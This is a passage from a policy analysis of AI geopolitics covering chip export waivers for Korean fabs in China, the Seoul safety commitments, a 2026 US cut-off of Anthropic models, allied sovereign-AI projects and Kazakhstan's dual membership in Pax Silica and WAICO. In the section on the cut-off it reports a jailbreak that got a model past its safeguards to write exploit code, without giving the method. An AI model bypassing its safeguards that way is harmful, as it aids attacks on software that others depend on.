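The Trump administration ended the arrangement in 2025. In *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025), BIS complained that no American-owned factory in China had the same privilege. BIS said it would license what the companies needed to run their existing factories, but not to expand or upgrade them. The formal rule, *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025), estimates that this will lead to about 1,000 extra licence applications a year, each requiring half an hour of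 paperwork. Uncertainty is a bigger problem than the paperwork, because a manufacturer can't easily plan production around tools that may not arrive.

The status lapsed on December 31, 2025. A day earlier, The Star's *US approves Samsung, SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026* (2025) reported that Washington had granted both companies licences for 2026.

Washington seems to have been more lenient about upgrades than it said it would be. Kwon (2026), in *삼성전자·SK하이닉스, 中 공장서 첨단 낸드 생산 추진*, relays a Reuters report from October that Samsung aims to make 40,000 wafers of 286-layer NAND a month at Xi'an by the end of 2027. A source said SK Hynix had approval for NAND of up to 240 layers at Dalian. Samsung says it is following American rules and not adding capacity, and Reuters could not establish how much of the equipment Washington had licensed.

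Washington has been stricter about expansion. SK Hynix wanted to send more American equipment to Dalian and use the extra revenue to help fund two NAND plants in New York State, together costing about $45 billion. Its American subsidiary, Solidigm, made the New York investment conditional on approval for Dalian. Solidigm dropped the New York plan on December 4, 2026, with the licences still not granted, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say* (2026). One source said a slowdown in the NAND market had contributed. Both companies will need new approvals for 2027 to keep importing American tools.

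### Whether delay worked for Seoul

Tran describes the waivers as "real options", a finance term for the right to make or abandon an investment later, with more information. In Tran's view, South Korea put off choosing between the United States and China, and its companies used the time to move capital and rearrange their supply chains.

Investment figures largely support this. TechNode's *Samsung and SK Hynix accelerate expansion in China* (2026) reports that the two companies put 1.5 trillion won, about $1 billion, into their Chinese factories in 2025. They plan to spend about 500 times as much, $518 billion, on chip plants at home, though over a longer period. They spent modestly to keep the Chinese factories competitive while most of their growth went elsewhere. In 2022, a sudden loss of American equipment would have endangered over a third of Samsung's NAND output and at least about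 40 percent of SK Hynix's DRAM output.

But SK Hynix also used the time to invest more in China. TrendForce cites a Korean newspaper report that the company's equipment spending there rose tenfold in 2025, with about 90 percent of it at Wuxi. The spending made sense if SK Hynix expected the rules to tighten, but it also left the company with more to lose the next time Washington changed them.

The objection to Tran is that the seller of an option normally cannot cancel it, whereas Washington could cancel the waivers and did. The waivers were still valuable, because three years of production are worth a great deal even if the fourth is in doubt, but they are much weaker evidence of leverage. Tran argues that Washington had to accommodate Seoul because too much pressure might push it towards Beijing. A simpler explanation is that American companies needed the memory. According to Export Compliance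 Daily's *BIS says VEU program is loophole* (2025), BIS spoke of avoiding harmful disruptions to supply chains when it extended the waivers in 2023.

Washington has largely let existing factories in China run while resisting new capacity there, as a government protecting its own memory supply would. If it had feared losing South Korea, it would have been less likely to let a $45 billion investment fall through over a delayed licence. Tran also counts South Korea's place in the top tier of the AI Diffusion Rule as a gain from hedging, but that advantage ended with the rule.

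Seoul has hardly used the leverage its HBM supplies give it. Korean companies would lose their best customers if they withheld HBM, and Brookings advises against using such supplies to exert pressure because that would invite a confrontation with Washington. After the New York plan ran into trouble, a commentary in China's state-run *Global Times* urged Korean companies to resist American pressure (Lee, 2026, *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea*).

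### What the waivers did for China and for the race

The South China Morning Post's 2021 figures allow a rough estimate of how much memory the waivers protected. If half of SK Hynix's DRAM was 15 percent of the world's supply, the company made about 30 percent of the total. Wuxi now makes about 40 percent of the company's DRAM, or about 12 percent of the world's if SK Hynix's market share is unchanged. Without American tools and parts, that output would probably have declined over several years, along with NAND output from Xi'an and Dalian.

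Chinese AI companies gained a steadier supply of ordinary memory, which their servers need, but no HBM. Chinese memory makers probably lost sales. According to figures from the research firm Omdia, reported by Kwon, Samsung and SK Hynix together held 50.5 percent of China's NAND market in the second quarter of 2026. Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), the leading Chinese producer, had 38.5 percent, up from 28 percent in 2025. If the Korean factories had declined sooner, YMTC would have gained many of their customers.

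YMTC is catching up anyway, though accounts differ on how far. In March, TrendForce (2026) cited a Korean report that YMTC was already mass-producing 294-layer NAND, but according to Kwon's October article it was making only small amounts. YMTC also plans to use half of a new plant for DRAM and to work with a partner on HBM, according to KrASIA's *China's CXMT and YMTC to massively expand memory output amid global crunch*. Tom's Hardware expects Chinese HBM to trail Korean HBM but thinks it may be good enough for AI in China.

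Uncertainty about the waivers may have helped China more than the waivers themselves. Gulf Times reported in August 2026 that Samsung and SK Hynix had spent about two years testing etching tools from AMEC, a Shanghai company, in case Washington cut off American ones. They have not decided whether to use the tools widely, but approval from two of the world's best memory makers would help AMEC sell to other chipmakers. So the Korean companies' hedge against American controls could strengthen the Chinese equipment industry that the controls are meant to hold back.

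The waivers also helped American AI. By keeping Wuxi's ordinary DRAM on the market, they made it easier for SK Hynix to use its Korean production lines for HBM, most of which goes to American chip designers. TechNode reports that both companies were using all their capacity, including the Chinese factories, to ease the memory shortage caused by AI investment. The waivers probably helped American developers slightly more than Chinese ones. Their effect is small compared with that of HBM, which goes mainly to the American side because Washington forbids most sales to China.

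### The Frontier AI Safety Commitments

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit on May 21 and 22, 2024. On the opening day, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories agreed to:

- assess the risks of a frontier model before they deploy it and, where appropriate, before and during training
- set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, and explain how they would keep models below them
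- refuse to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not do so
- assign responsibility for these duties within the company and report publicly on how they carried them out.

The text, reproduced in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, also sets the February 2025 deadline for publishing a safety framework, which G42 met. The commitments were voluntary, so each company chose its own thresholds and no outside body could punish a company that missed the deadline.

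| Country | Companies that signed at the summit | Known to have published a framework by March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | All except IBM and Inflection AI |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung | Naver |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | G42 |
| Canada | Cohere | Cohere |
| France | Mistral AI | None |
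| China | Zhipu | None |

At least ten of the sixteen therefore published a framework, though xAI's was only a draft. Anthropic and OpenAI had released theirs in 2023, so the summit did not prompt those. Its influence is clearer among the companies that published just before the Paris meeting, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Cohere and G42. The deadline probably got several of them to write down rules they would otherwise have left vague or put off.

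Published frameworks vary in how well outsiders can check them. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), a comparison of AI developers, found at least two frameworks that did not mention internal or external audits, and no public framework for several other developers. It is also hard to show that any company delayed or cancelled a model because of what it signed in Seoul, since the company might have had commercial reasons or might never have announced the decision.

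### Zhipu after Seoul

Zhipu, a Beijing company founded by researchers from Tsinghua University and now known as Z.ai, was the only Chinese developer to sign at the summit. It missed the February 2025 deadline for publishing a framework and still had not published one that summer. It is unclear whether it has since. Without published thresholds, nobody outside the company can tell whether one of its models has crossed them. This matters more because Zhipu releases the weights of many of its models.

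In January 2025, the United States put Zhipu on its Entity List over alleged military ties, restricting the company's access to American technology, according to The Biggish's *Zhipu AI IPO prospectus flags compliance burden from six Chinese AI regulations*. The same article describes Zhipu as still presenting itself as a supporter of international safety standards. The listing may have given Zhipu less reason to cooperate with a Western-led process, but it came only a month before the deadline, so it cannot explain why Zhipu had published nothing in the eight months before the listing.

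Zhipu did sign similar safety commitments at home, which a Chinese industry alliance issued in December 2024. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* lists Alibaba and Baidu alongside Zhipu among the first signatories. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found strong similarities between these commitments and the Seoul text. Both ask companies to test models for severe threats by attacking them as an adversary would, to be open about what their models can do, and to create internal teams or structures for safety.

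This is the best evidence that a safety norm passed through Seoul to China, and it fits Acharya's account of localisation. But the similarities Carnegie describes do not include the promise to abandon a model whose risks are too high, which was the most demanding part of the Seoul text and the most relevant to a race. Chinese companies could also have learned the other practices directly from American developers' published policies.

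South Korea's contribution is hard to separate from Britain's. Britain held the first summit in the series, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and the UK government presented the Seoul commitments as building on what countries had agreed there. South Korea gave the process an Asian host and brought in two of its companies, but there is little sign that it carried proposals between Washington and Beijing. China's government did not join the separate statement that ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued at the summit.

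The obligation was specific enough for outsiders to see that Zhipu, the only Chinese company to sign at the summit, had missed the deadline, but it bound neither the US nor the Chinese government. In 2026, CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, assessed the capabilities, security and safeguards of Zhipu's GLM-5.2 without an intermediary. A broker has less to offer when one power can test the other's released models itself, though such tests don't cover models still in development.

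### The 2025 APEC statement

South Korea had a more independent role in 2025, when it chaired APEC, a forum of 21 Pacific economies. On November 1, leaders meeting in Gyeongju adopted the APEC AI Initiative, a plan for 2026 to 2030. APEC works by consensus, so the United States and China both had to accept the text. Xi Jinping attended, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent represented the United States after Trump left the country.

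American agreement was uncertain. At the Paris summit nine months earlier, the United States had refused to sign an AI declaration that China signed. South Korea proposed the APEC initiative and steered it through the negotiations, so the initiative is a better example of Seoul acting as a broker than the 2024 commitments are.

To reach agreement, members settled for a text that requires very little of them. It encourages them to use AI across their economies, train their people and attract private investment in AI infrastructure. It refers to trustworthy AI in general terms but does not require anyone to test a frontier model, report an incident or hold back a dangerous system. Because the goals are voluntary, an outsider would struggle to say what counts as a breach.

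The initiative is not known to have changed either power's conduct on AI safety. More investment in infrastructure could even add to the compute available for the race. At the same meeting, Xi promoted China's plan for a world AI organisation, which became WAICO the following July.

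## The June 2026 cut-off of American models and the response of US allies

On June 12, 2026, South Korea and every other US ally lost access to Anthropic's two newest models because the US government had barred foreign nationals from using them. It lifted the ban 18 days later. Most of these allies had been leaning towards the United States, so the episode is a good test of whether American restrictions push countries to hedge.

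### From wider access to none

In April, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so that they could repair their own systems first. They found more than 10,000 serious flaws. On June 2, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The Free Press Journal lists Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and India among these countries. A week later, Anthropic released two newer models that share one underlying system. It gave the public Fable 5, which has strong safeguards, and gave a small group of cyber defenders Mythos 5, which has fewer.

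| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2 | Anthropic widens access to Mythos Preview; President Trump signs an order creating voluntary government reviews of frontier models |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic disables them for everyone |
| June 26 | Commerce lets "trusted partners" use Mythos 5; OpenAI limits its new GPT-5.6 to selected partners |
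| June 30 | Commerce lifts the controls on Anthropic's models |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide |
| July 9 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off Americans too. The directive named only the two new models, so the foreign organisations that had joined on June 2 probably kept access to Mythos Preview.

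OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it was releasing the model first to a small group of partners because the US government had asked it to, and that this should not become "the long-term default". The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that officials approved access customer by customer. They cleared the public release after CAISI, the government's testing centre, had run additional tests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 launches Thursday*.

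Allied organisations waited longest for Mythos 5. When the controls ended, Anthropic restored access for a set of US organisations but was still coordinating with the government about access for partners abroad. Quartz (2026) described the model as still restricted on July 9.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

The Commerce Department acted through an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export and takes effect without a public rule. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions the letter cited. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The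 law firm found no precedent for using these provisions against every foreign person.

It is also doubtful that answering a foreigner's question counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that users never see the model's weights or source code, and that BIS had treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. BIS's older position on remote access also let Chinese companies rent chips in Johor. Commerce could reply that a rival can extract the technology by training its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. According to the essay, this argument is unlikely to succeed because the rules do not treat ordinary compiled software as a release of technology, even though engineers can work backwards from it to the source code. Lawfare, however, found the legal framework plausible on its face. An Anthropic customer with employees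 in Canada sued on June 23.

### The safety case for the restriction

The government acted after Amazon researchers reported a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this revealed nothing dangerous, because several weaker models found the same flaws and every model Anthropic tested, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an interest in that finding. According to S&P Global, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. It is hard to choose between the two accounts without seeing that evaluation.

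There are reasons for caution besides that one report. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. For most of the organisations in its programme, it estimated that a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. An official who hears that someone has bypassed such a model's safeguards cannot know within a day how extensive the bypass is, and a mistaken suspension is easier to reverse than a successful attack on a power grid. Anthropic also expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. Until then, each month of restricted access gives defenders time to repair flaws.

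Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law, but that this order did not meet that standard.

In response to the restriction, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also refuses harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic also promised the US government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to help test them, and prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks.

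Nationality is a poor guide to who is dangerous, since a ban on foreigners shuts out a British hospital along with a Russian intelligence officer and does nothing about an American criminal. The ban also makes software harder to defend, because many of the foreign organisations in Anthropic's programme maintain software that other countries use. If Chinese developers reach the same capability within a year, limits on American models alone will no longer protect anyone. A lasting restriction would need a similar one from China, which nobody obtained in June, as the new promises were only between an American company and its own government.

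### What allied governments did next

Allied politicians mostly responded by demanding more AI capacity of their own. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, criticised his country's regulators for putting safety ahead of competitive AI. Gabriel Attal, a French presidential candidate, declared that "the AI war has already begun". As one would expect from Leicht and Ball's argument about adoption, governments that had lost access asked for access and capacity, and showed little interest in using the cut-off to press Washington for safety rules that would also bind China.

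France made the clearest new decision. On June 16, Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced that the country would adopt an AI model based on technology from the French developer Mistral (Kim, 2026, *Mythos Export Controls?*). He added that the domestic intelligence agency had chosen a French company, ChapsVision, to replace the American firm Palantir. That change was probably under way before the cut-off, since an intelligence agency is unlikely to choose a supplier in four days. Britain and the EU meanwhile lobbied Washington for exemptions (Chandler, 2026, *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of ‘sovereign AI’ Strategies*). Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, proposed pooling compute with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain.

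The larger projects all began earlier.

| Project | Before June 12 | After June 12 | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU technological sovereignty package | Published June 3 | Under discussion | €422 billion ($490 billion) over a decade, financing unconfirmed |
| EU gigafactories | Announced February 2025 | Tender opened July 30 | Up to €10 billion public, at least €20 billion private |
| Japan's Noetra | Government programme open to bids since late March | Selected June 30 | $2.4 billion this fiscal year, about $6.1 billion over five years |
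| South Korea's national models | Several consortia already competing | Competition continues | Public support for the consortia |
| Mistral | An established company with outside investors | In funding talks by June 16 | $3.5 billion sought |

Five American companies are likely to spend more than $700 billion in 2026. At that rate, they would spend as much as Noetra's subsidy for the year in about 30 hours, and as much as Mistral was seeking in less than two days. The EU package would come to about $49 billion a year, or 7 percent of the American figure, if the European Commission finds the money. The Commission's record is discouraging, because the public commitment to the gigafactories fell during the 18 months between the announcement and the tender, according to Brookings.

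Noetra will build AI models for robots and factories, with investment from 44 companies and organisations. Asia Times reports that it does not intend to compete with OpenAI or other makers of general-purpose models, although an early report, *SoftBank, NEC, Sony and Honda form new Japan-made AI venture* (The Nation Thailand), said it aimed to overtake US and Chinese firms. *Nvidia and Japan unveil world's first national AI infrastructure* (James, 2026) puts the capacity of its planned data centre at 140 MW, less than that of the two buildings Khazna has finished in Abu Dhabi.

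Mistral is the EU's best candidate for a general-purpose supplier, but it too relies on Nvidia for chips and on Microsoft for money and customers. A French ministry that switches to Mistral is therefore protected against an order like the one of June 12, but still exposed to American chip controls. The South Korean project has produced results faster. Four Korean models from the first half of 2026 made Epoch AI's list of notable models, so their developers had started well before the cut-off.

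The EU also joined Pax Silica, the US-led coalition, in late June, after France dropped its initial opposition. It did so in the same weeks that European politicians were calling the cut-off a wake-up call.

### Chinese models as a fallback

Companies that lost Fable 5 could switch to another American model instead of a Chinese one, because Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, and its American competitors' models stayed online. France, the ally that reacted most strongly, chose a domestic supplier. A wider turn to Chinese open-weight models would be hard to measure, because download counts do not show who runs a model or how much. It would also be hard to attribute to the cut-off, since these models were already attracting users with their low prices. Brookings thinks those low prices weaken the commercial case for building another general-purpose model in Europe or Japan.

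Beijing could stop Chinese companies from publishing the next version of an open model, but it could not recall the current one. To do so, it could use its list of technologies that need an export licence, to which it added recommendation algorithms in 2020 during the dispute over a forced sale of TikTok.

China has a good reason to keep publishing open models, since they attract users wherever Washington restricts access to American ones. But an open Chinese model as capable as Mythos 5 would also help anyone who wanted to attack Chinese banks or power stations. Beijing would then face much the same choice that Washington faced in June, and if it also restricted access, third countries would lose both American and Chinese models for the same reason.

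### Four scenarios for middle powers

The value of a fallback depends on how good it is compared with the model it replaces. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, a Carnegie Endowment analysis, Winter-Levy (2026) builds four scenarios from two variables. These are the speed of progress at the frontier and the "frontier premium", meaning the gap between the best systems and open or otherwise cheap alternatives. Fast progress with a large gap leads to the scenario called Chokepoint World. The other three are Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage.

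In Chokepoint World, large amounts of compute bring dramatic gains, developers learn to prevent distillation and keep their methods secret, and the United States stays ahead in chips. Washington then has the means and the motive to restrict its best systems. For a state that hedges by keeping a second supplier of models, the four combinations would probably have the following results.

| | Small gap | Large gap |
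|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | Hedging works well, because a downloaded model stays useful for years | Hedging protects routine services, and there is time to negotiate access to better systems |
| Fast progress | Hedging works if the country keeps replacing its models and has enough chips | Hedging mostly fails, because no alternative can do the same work |

Stanford FSI makes a related distinction between tasks for which "good enough" AI will do and tasks that need frontier models. A tax office that uses a model to sort letters can hedge in any of the four worlds, but a cyber-defence agency whose attackers use the newest models may not be able to hedge at all in the right-hand column.

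The evidence from June on the gap between American and Chinese models is mixed. Kimi K2.7 matched Fable 5 on the exploit that alarmed Washington, which suggests the gap is small for that task. Yet Anthropic thought its rivals were 6 to 12 months behind Mythos Preview. A nine-month lag matters more when models improve faster, so the gap in capability can widen even if Chinese developers stay the same number of months behind. Carnegie accepts that the size of the gap and the pace of progress are linked. It also expects restrictions to tighten if progress accelerates, so hedging would protect states least when they were most likely to need it.

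Carnegie advises countries in the Chokepoint World scenario to find a position in the supply chain that makes the United States reluctant to cut them off. It judges such leverage useful in almost every scenario. South Korea has this leverage through memory chips, but most states that buy American chips and download Chinese models have nothing comparable.

### Modular sovereignty and its critics

Brookings proposes "modular sovereignty", in which middle powers secure their independence at a few important layers and accept dependence at others. They would share large training runs, computing centres, testing and other things that need scale, while keeping control of their own applications. They would begin with hospitals, power grids, ports and other critical systems, where a buyer may care more about who controls the technology than about its price. Governments would promise to buy from one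 another's companies, giving them enough revenue to borrow against.

Money is the main difficulty. Brookings estimates that a credible effort would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the most plausible European and national sources could provide tens of billions. The EU could borrow more, but every member state must agree to changes to the long-term budget, and members still compete to host the computing centres.

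Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, written for Cambridge's Bennett School, calls total self-reliance an illusion. Brookings also rejects self-reliance, and both recommend cooperation among middle powers, but they differ over what to share. Liu prefers small groups of countries with complementary specialities. In Liu's example, optical components for AI chips, a French company supplies the base material, an Israeli one the wafers, and American and Swedish ones the lasers. Such groups cost far less than a joint training run. They would not have given anyone a replacement for Fable 5, but they might make Washington more careful about whom it cuts off.

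Liu also warns that attempts at self-reliance can lead countries to use ordinary trade as a weapon. When Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, South Korea built up its own producers to end its dependence on Japan. It did reduce its exposure, which could encourage supporters of sovereignty, but one group of chemicals is much easier to learn to make than frontier AI.

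The opposite advice is to align with one superpower. Chatham House treats this as a reasonable choice for states with serious security threats or little technical capacity, because they get the most advanced technology quickly without paying to develop it. But it also leaves them exposed when the superpower's priorities change. The June cut-off was an unusually clear example, because the order made no exception for British users even though Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. Still, allies got Fable 5 back within three weeks, sooner than any of them could have built a substitute.

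Alignment therefore seems to protect better against short interruptions than against a long one. In a long one, an ally would want some systems that keep running without American permission, which modular sovereignty is meant to provide. The two approaches can coexist, and Japan is already trying both. It belongs to Pax Silica and has a national developer that runs on American chips.

### Does restriction cause hedging, and hedging more restriction?

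Critics of the June order feared a loop in which Washington restricts access, allies look for other suppliers, and Washington sees this as disloyalty and adds further restrictions. There is some evidence that restrictions lead allies to look elsewhere. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, compares the cut-off with Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks about American surveillance, which came when Kerry was acting commerce secretary. The leaks prompted calls for a "European internet" and years of legal disputes over data, and the distrust outlasted the reforms President Obama made in response.

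However, the comparison also shows that distrust may do little to change what people buy. More than a decade after Snowden's disclosures, the EU still depends on suppliers outside the bloc for 70 percent of its cloud computing, according to figures Nolan cites. In 2026, some 46 countries were already funding about 135 sovereign AI projects, so the cut-off gave new arguments to people who had advocated such projects for years. It may have more effect on future government budgets.

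There is less evidence for the second half of the loop. Washington issued the June order because of a jailbreak, and nothing suggests that allied hedging played a part. It then lifted the order when talk about sovereignty was at its height, the opposite of what would be expected if the loop held. The best evidence for this half is the State Department's draft letter of August, which would discourage membership of competing initiatives but has not been sent, as far as anyone knows. Brookings also expects Washington to resist a joint effort by middle powers, but this is a forecast.

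US restrictions and allied hedging could also increase together without either causing the other. As models become more dangerous, Washington has more reason to limit them and allies have more to lose from being without them. *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (Shamir, 2026) argues that restrictions on frontier AI would have come eventually. If so, allies cannot prevent the next restriction by hedging less, and it will alarm them to some degree whatever Washington does. Washington can still do much to limit the damage by warning allies in advance and telling them what would restore their access.

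### A third group of developers

In the interview with Reed, Leicht proposed that allied democracies build frontier models together, at a cost of about $500 billion over four years. That is about $125 billion a year, less than a fifth of what the five American companies are likely to spend in 2026 but far more than any allied government has committed.

In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, the danger from an extra team depends on how close it gets to the leader. Suppose the teams know each other's strength and China trails the American leader by 0.5 with full enmity (1). The leader's safety level is then limited to its lead divided by the enmity, or 0.5. If the same limit applies separately to each follower, an allied developer with half that enmity would make the leader less careful only if it came within 0.25. An ally in a distant third place would make no difference. The risk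 would rise if nobody could tell how far behind the ally was, although allied governments that publish their budgets would find it hard to hide a frontier project.

A third supplier could also lower the stakes for the United States and China. If allies could fall back on a frontier model of their own, neither country could gain as much by locking them out, and in the model of Roussel and colleagues a smaller prize makes it easier for both sides to pause. This would work only if Beijing believed the allied developer was independent. If the developer belonged to American allies and trained on Nvidia chips under US jurisdiction, Beijing would see it as an addition to the American side and have more reason to speed up.

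The allied projects now under way are too small or too specialised to add a competitor to the frontier race or to end allies' dependence on American models. Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, told Nolan that Europe should concentrate on smaller, more efficient models and questioned whether closing a gap of a few percentage points would justify the cost of an all-out race. Governments that took that advice would stay out of the race but would still depend on Washington for tasks that only frontier models can do, and frontier models are the ones Washington is most likely to restrict again.

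## Kazakhstan: joining both the American and the Chinese AI blocs

On June 25, 2026, while American allies were still waiting to regain access to Anthropic's newest models, Kazakhstan joined the US-led Pax Silica. On July 16, it became a founding member of China's WAICO. Zhaslan Madiyev, Kazakhstan's AI minister, signed for the country both times. No other country is known to have joined both bodies. Kazakhstan is therefore the best available test of whether Washington and Beijing will tolerate a country belonging to both, and whether such a country can bring a safety rule from one bloc to the other.

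### How Pax Silica grew

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025, and published counts of its signatories have differed since. Particle.news' *U.S. and Partners Sign Pax Silica to Build Trusted AI Supply Chains* lists seven founding signatories, while the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026) gives eleven, perhaps because it includes countries that signed soon afterwards.

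| Date | Members | New since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| December 12, 2025 | 7 | United States, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Britain, Israel, Singapore |
| Just before Kazakhstan joined | 15 | Finland, Greece, India, Norway, Qatar, Sweden, the Philippines, the UAE |
| June 25, 2026 | 21 | Kazakhstan, Argentina, Costa Rica, Germany, the Netherlands, the EU |
| September 2026 | 24 | – |

The second row comes from the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative to Develop AI Infrastructure* (2026), which names 14 partners besides the United States. The third row comes from The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). The June list may be incomplete, because MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports ten new signatories that week. Adding those ten to the 14 earlier partners gives 24, which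 would match the figure Brookings gave in September if Brookings did not count the United States.

In the non-binding founding declaration, governments commit to securing the whole AI supply chain through joint projects, co-investment and safeguards for sensitive technologies. In March 2026, the Carnegie Endowment noted that Washington was promising "trusted partners" access to the full range of AI technology and had so far attached no licensing requirements. Martina (2026) reports in *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (Reuters) that members can share in investment opportunities and that the framework is intended to move them towards joint export controls.

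On the day Kazakhstan joined, 35 countries signed a separate American declaration, the AI Opportunity Statement. MLex describes it as a commitment to favour growth over strict regulation. A government that has signed it will find it awkward to ask Washington for mandatory safety tests.

### What WAICO's founders signed

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world AI organisation in July 2025, as China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) reported. A year later, 29 countries signed the founding agreement, including China, Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kenya and Serbia. None of the founders is a Western or strongly Western-aligned state, according to India's World. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Georgia, signed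 at the end of July. That brought the total to at least 37.

Kazakhstan's decision to join WAICO was less unusual than its decision to join Pax Silica. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), by the RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states, also lists Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan among the founders. None of those three is in Pax Silica.

The WAICO agreement is a treaty that enters into force once three states have ratified it, according to Magliveras's (2026) article-by-article analysis. It creates a Council of all members and a Secretariat. It also restricts the organisation to civilian AI, so WAICO has no mandate over military uses, where the rivalry between the United States and China is most dangerous.

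The Council decides by consensus. If that fails "after every effort has been exhausted", it can decide by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting, as long as two-thirds of all members attend. With 29 members, 20 would have to attend and 14 could then carry a decision. (Magliveras gives 13, but two-thirds of 20 is 13.3.) With only three members, two could carry any decision, so China and one partner could in principle write the organisation's first rules before most founders had ratified.

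One of WAICO's four purposes is to address AI risks jointly and promote "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy AI". Its functions include aligning members' governance rules and technical standards. None of the purposes and functions Magliveras describes requires a member to test a model, report an incident or restrain a developer. But he thinks WAICO could later adopt binding principles without a new treaty. That possibility is the best reason to think safety norms might develop there, though such principles would bind China but not the United States.

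WAICO may matter more at first for what it distributes. In *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert views from the Slovak research institute CEIAS, Veronika Blablová says WAICO mostly brings together things China already does with individual countries. Xi Jinping has promised developing countries AI training, cooperation centres and an AI-based weather warning system. Blablová expects norms to spread more through Chinese infrastructure and models than through documents. She also cites studies in which some leading Chinese models were easier to jailbreak than comparable Western ones, so WAICO could improve safety in many countries if it got Chinese developers to test more rigorously.

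Another contributor, Michael Caster of the human-rights group ARTICLE 19, is more suspicious and thinks China will use WAICO to make state control of information look like normal AI governance. Members would then promote that control elsewhere. "Safe AI" could therefore mean AI that does not help to build weapons, or AI that does not criticise a government. A state promoting a WAICO norm on safe AI elsewhere would have to make clear which it meant.

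### What each body asks of its members

| | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Non-binding declaration | Treaty, once three states ratify |
| Who can join | Partners that Washington trusts | Any state, with the Council's approval |
| Money | Joint investment in projects | Annual contributions, set partly by national wealth |
| Leaving | No binding commitment to end | At least one year's written notice |
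| Safety | Protects sensitive technology from rivals | A general aim, and coordination of standards |
| Ties with the other bloc | The State Department objects to them | No bar in the membership terms |

Each body's legal form is a poor guide to how much it demands. WAICO's treaty would require Kazakhstan to do little more than pay its dues and give notice before leaving. Pax Silica imposes no legal obligations, but Washington expects a loyalty that could limit Kazakhstan's dealings with China. A government that read only the two texts would reasonably conclude that it could join both.

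### Uranium, electricity and what Kazakhstan gets in return

*Kazakhstan's Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (The Times of Central Asia, 2026) reports that Kazakhstan mined about 40 percent of the world's uranium in 2025 and was the source of 28 percent of the uranium delivered to American civilian reactors, second only to Canada. Nuclear plants generate a little under a fifth of American electricity, so roughly 5 percent of it comes from Kazakh uranium.

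Most of the leverage Kazakhstan has from its uranium is hard to use. Reactor operators hold stocks of fuel, so a short interruption in supply would change little, and in a long one Kazakhstan would lose some of its best customers. Kazakhstan was selling this uranium long before Pax Silica existed, so membership adds something only if it leads to new mines, processing plants or power stations.

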